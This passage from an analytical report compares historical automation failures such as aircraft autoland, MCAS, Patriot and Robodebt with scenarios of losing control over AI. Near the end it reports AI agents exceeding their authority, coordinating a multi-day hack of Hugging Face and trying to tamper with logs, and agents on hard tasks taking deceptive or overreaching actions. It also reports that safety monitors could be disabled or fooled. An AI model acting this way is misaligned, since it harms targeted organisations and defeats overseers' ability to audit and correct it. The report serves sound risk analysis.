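Removing the equipment did no serious harm, because nothing else had come to depend on it and crews went back to landing by hand in clearer weather, which they could still do. This is one of the few cases here in which an organisation took authority back without a disaster prompting it.

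The board had two advantages that regulators of other systems lacked. First, a pilot who cannot see the runway obviously cannot take over if the automatic system fails. Brown and Gurney, in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, note general international agreement that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility required an automatic system that could keep working after a failure. Second, the argument was public and international. Easson recalls that American officials preferred to help the pilot land by hand, but changed their minds after they had the British system fitted to one of their own aircraft in 1961.

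Mayes, an engineer at Smiths Industries, which made the Trident's system, wrote in *Autolanding and Safety* that the board's requirements in 1968 were still technical notes and working drafts. The board was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. It had first decided what result it wanted and left the method open.

### Rules that force an earlier look

Automatic landing changed how regulators certify aircraft in general. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) describes the reasoning that followed. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours, perhaps a tenth of them caused by aircraft systems. Regulators set a lower target of one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed there were 100 different failures that could each be fatal, so they allowed each one to occur once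 per billion flying hours.

It is hard to prove that such targets save lives, because aircraft improved in many other ways over the same years. Even the Trident's 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980 could show, at best, that the risk was below about 1 in 17,000 per landing. The VC10 is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a standard set in advance can keep a system from being given authority it does not qualify for.

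A target is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are sound. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS belonged to this tradition and assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Vincent points out that no systematic process checks whether such assumptions hold throughout an aircraft's working life. Landing equipment provided a fatal example in February 2009, when a faulty radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines 737 approaching Amsterdam gave a reading near zero and the automatic throttle cut the engines' power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The crew noticed too late, and nine people died. Airlines had been seeing faults in these altimeters for years.

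Requirements seem to matter more than recommendations. In 1965 the Federal Power Commission recommended frequent checks of relay settings but could not require them, and in 2003 relays again disconnected lines that had no fault. US reliability rules have carried penalties since June 2007, and one now covers that kind of disconnection, but large blackouts are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to settle much. In 2020 Congress required that the FAA be told about systems that act without a command from the crew, but that requirement has no record to judge yet.

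Robodebt is the clearest evidence, because the warning hardly changed but its effect did. The department kept averaging incomes through more than two years of tribunal decisions against it. It stopped within about two months once the Solicitor-General had reached the same conclusion and a binding court ruling was expected.

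## How far these cases apply to AI

Writers on the risks of AI disagree about whether people would lose control of it suddenly, gradually or not at all, and they draw on history in different ways. By AI they mean systems that learn from data and can do many kinds of task, the best-known today being the language models behind chatbots and coding tools.

### One decisive moment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a sudden loss of control over AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI if it were built. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees, explains in *Book Review* that the claim covers AI built under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques.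 Developers can correct their mistakes while an AI is too weak to resist, but they get only one attempt at the first AI strong enough to resist. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach after launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use history to show that people ignore warnings. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes their examples of leaded petrol and Chornobyl, then answers with failed predictions of catastrophe, from Malthus on population to the Y2K computer bug. Neither list shows how often such warnings turn out to be right. Y2K is also an awkward example because programmers spent years repairing old code before 2000, so the lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary.

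### Many small delegations

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejected the picture of a sudden AI takeover. He feared that machine learning would make society better at getting whatever it can measure, at the expense of what it can't. He also thought some systems might learn to expand their own influence and later cause sudden breakdowns. He drew his comparisons from competitive economies and natural ecosystems, not from automation failures. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers and concluded that "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

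Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied these, their reason to serve people would weaken, and firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Their main precedents are political. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the tobacco industry used its money to shape policy and culture. They mention trading and recommendation algorithms only as a small share of decisions that people have already delegated. They consider earlier automation a poor guide because it took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, but they call for historical analysis of similar dynamics in past transitions.

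The older cases support part of this argument. Stock exchanges automated to keep their customers, as the theory predicts. But Robodebt had no competitor, and the Australian government removed the officers' checks simply to save money, so oversight can disappear without competition. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Organisations sometimes interrupted the older transfers of authority, as when British Airways removed automatic landing from its VC10s.

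### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on history more than the other writers do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power had still not shown up in productivity statistics, because factories had to be redesigned around it. They also expect institutions to keep control of AI. Steamboat and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the costs.

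Their argument uses several of the cases in this report. They cite the flash crash as a failure that led to new curbs on trading, and aviation as an industry that holds AI to its existing safety standards. News feeds are their main exception, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm and regulators have been slow. They exclude military AI, so their claims don't cover nuclear warning or Patriot. They are also sceptical of having a person approve every action, because they think the person ends up approving actions without real scrutiny or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and actions that people can reverse.

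Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a system must prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. British automatic landing fits this account well, but other cases fit badly. The Army thought Patriot's automatic mode had proved itself against Scuds in 1991, but the traffic in 2003 included friendly aircraft. Boeing gave MCAS its low-speed role without testing how crews would cope with a false activation and the alarms that came with it. A good record in one setting can lead people to extend a system's authority to another where the record means little.

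### A developer that counts its own delegation

In most of the older cases nobody counted how much a system did alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes such figures about its own work. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and the rest from Fortune (2026).

| What the figure covers | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
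| Code of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that the tool itself wrote | – | About 90%, as reported in January 2026 |
| Microsoft's code that AI generates, according to its chief executive | – | About 30% in April 2025 |
| US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI wrote | – | About 29%, in a study published in January 2026 |

An AI can write code without having authority to put it into use, so the important question is who checks the code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers spent the same time on review as before, each line would get an eighth as much attention. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges, and the company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents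 on its claude.ai website.

Control over most of one task can still mean a modest share of the whole job. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. If AI removed a task that took up a share $f$ of the work, the whole would go faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

which reaches 2 only when the task had filled half the time.

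These figures are earlier and more open than anything Boeing told the public about MCAS. But Anthropic chooses the definitions and has a commercial interest in Claude seeming capable. The figures also don't measure what would happen if Claude were suddenly unavailable, which is the test of critical authority. One employee told the company that they had written no code themselves for about five months.

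### One task or many

Each older system had a single function. MCAS could push an aircraft's nose down, but it could not alter maintenance records or write Boeing's replies to the FAA. Engineers could therefore state the limits of a system's authority in degrees or dollars, and people could respond to a failure without relying on the system that had failed.

A general system can do the work and also be part of the fallback. Claude writes Anthropic's code, reviews it and helps engineers trace faults, so one weakness could affect both the work and the check on it. In this respect the danger is probably greater than in the older cases. But general ability could also prevent some errors like those in the older cases. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado by a few programmed criteria and did not take into account that a jet descending towards a base in Kuwait was likely to be friendly. A system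 that could use such information might have avoided the mistake.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Investigators could eventually work out what most of the older systems would do by reading their rules. Ontario's relay had a fixed setting, and Robodebt used an averaging formula. Engineers train a language model instead of writing its rules, so they cannot read in advance how it will behave. The closest precedents are Facebook's ranking software and the Dutch risk model.

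Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so it was partly copying the diagnosis it was supposed to make. They cite such failures as a reason complex models spread slowly where errors are dangerous. But this tool did reach hospitals, where its performance exposed the problem.

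Learned behaviour makes AI harder to check than a relay, but written rules helped only the people who read them, and Ontario's operators did not know the relay's setting. Unlike relays, language models can also produce reasoning that people can read. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the most advanced models worked through hard tasks in ordinary language, which makes monitoring their reasoning likely to work. The monitoring systems METR examined caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them.

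### Speed of adoption

In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence of slow adoption. Adoption in software development has since been much faster. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to over 80% in about 15 months. In the eight older cases where a warning came before the event that forced recognition, the median delay was between five and six years.

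The trend extends beyond Anthropic, which is unusual because it makes the tool and employs expert programmers. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code themselves, has more than doubled since late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Delegation can also decline. Anthropic found that people using Claude's website had begun to hand over whole tasks more often than they worked through them with Claude, but by November 2025 working through them together was again more common. Fast adoption in programming is also weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread in aviation, where a regulator has to approve the change.

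If adoption stays fast, people will have less time to react than the older cases suggest. But people often wasted the extra years in those cases, as they did after John Hawley's warning about Patriot. Slow adoption helps only if a warning reaches someone able and willing to act on it.

### Many copies, one error

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million pieces of work on public GitHub attributable to coding agents. Claude Code produced 77% of them, and the top three tools together produced 91%. The units differ between tools, so these shares only roughly indicate concentration.

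Suppose 100 companies each depend on a coding system with a 1% chance per year of a serious hidden fault. If the systems are unrelated, about one company is hit in an average year, and the others can carry on. If all 100 use the same system, the average is still one company a year, but all 100 are hit at once, about once a century. Triple-A mortgage securities had the same weakness, since their models underestimated how many borrowers could default together. The data centres in Virginia that disconnected within moments of one another are a smaller example.

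A shared system is also quicker to repair. Airbus restored an earlier version of the software on most of the affected aircraft within days of its 2025 recall. Correcting thousands of different designs would have taken far longer. This advantage depends on finding the fault before it causes failures everywhere and on having a safe earlier version to restore.

### Aims, persuasion and concealment

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), OpenAI's agents exceeded their authority and coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. None of the older systems could have planned such an attack. MCAS kept pushing against Lion Air's pilots because their use of the trim switches reset it, not because it had a plan to defeat them.

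METR's June report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This significantly limits the evidence for a takeover, though it describes only the systems of mid-2026.

In the older cases, people concealed information. Officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and Boeing apparently never told the FAA about its ten-second simulator result. The machines' records were often the best evidence against people's accounts, as when the data tapes from the Vincennes showed that the airliner had been climbing. Investigators may not always have such a record of what an AI did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face hack, says the agents tried to tamper with logs.

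Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies. The AI Futures Project says such control is not enough without alignment, which means giving the system the aims its developers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a hurried reviewer could still approve bad work, since doing so need not go against any obvious interest of their own. The older cases offer almost no reassurance about deception, because none of those systems had anything to gain by hiding a fault.

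### Whether anyone could repair the damage

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash, Australia refunded its welfare recipients and Boeing redesigned MCAS. These fixes came too late for the people who had died, but the survivors could still change the systems. After a nuclear launch based on a false warning, people would have had far less opportunity to learn from the mistake. The disagreement about AI is largely about whether its failures would be more like the first three or like a mistaken launch.

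Let $r$ be the chance that a serious failure is beyond repair. If failures are independent, the chance of still being able to recover after $k$ of them is

$$(1-r)^k$$

If each failure independently has a probability $r$ of being unrecoverable, the chance of recovering from ten failures in a row is about 90% when $r$ is 1%, but only 11% when $r$ is 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of learning from accidents works well if $r$ stays small. Yudkowsky and Soares think $r$ would be close to 1 for the first superhuman system, however many weaker systems people had repaired before. Past recoveries cannot refute this view, because they all come from before the point at which Yudkowsky and Soares expect $r$ to jump.

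In the gradual accounts, $r$ rises slowly because the institutions that would make repairs come to depend on AI too. Robodebt's averaging ended once a binding court ruling was expected, and the courts did not rely on the department's software. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which AI helps write and interpret laws and run agencies. The older cases contain no example of this, since at least some of the courts, regulators and legislatures that dealt with each failure could work without the failed system.

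### Institutions more than machines

The machines in these cases had little in common. A distance relay compares a measurement with a setting, while Facebook's ranking software predicts how each reader will react. But the organisations around them made similar mistakes. Several used a familiar name for a major change or overlooked the combined effect of a series of small ones, and some relied on staff who lacked the time or information to step in. AI developers and their customers face the same pressures to save money and move quickly, so these findings probably apply to them too. The cases also suggest what to check now, such as how many minutes a reviewer spends on each change and whether a company could work for a week without its AI.

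The cases provide much less evidence about how an AI would behave. Autopilots could not scheme against their pilots, so the fact that none did is no evidence about a system that can plan. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares lists three questions their book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Older automation bears mainly on the third, because what happens before then depends on companies, regulators and operators. It supports practical proposals such as the one described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.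 METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. Aviation has worked this way for decades, and an outside investigation traced the dives of Qantas flight 72 to a filter that Airbus's own reviews had passed almost 20 years earlier.
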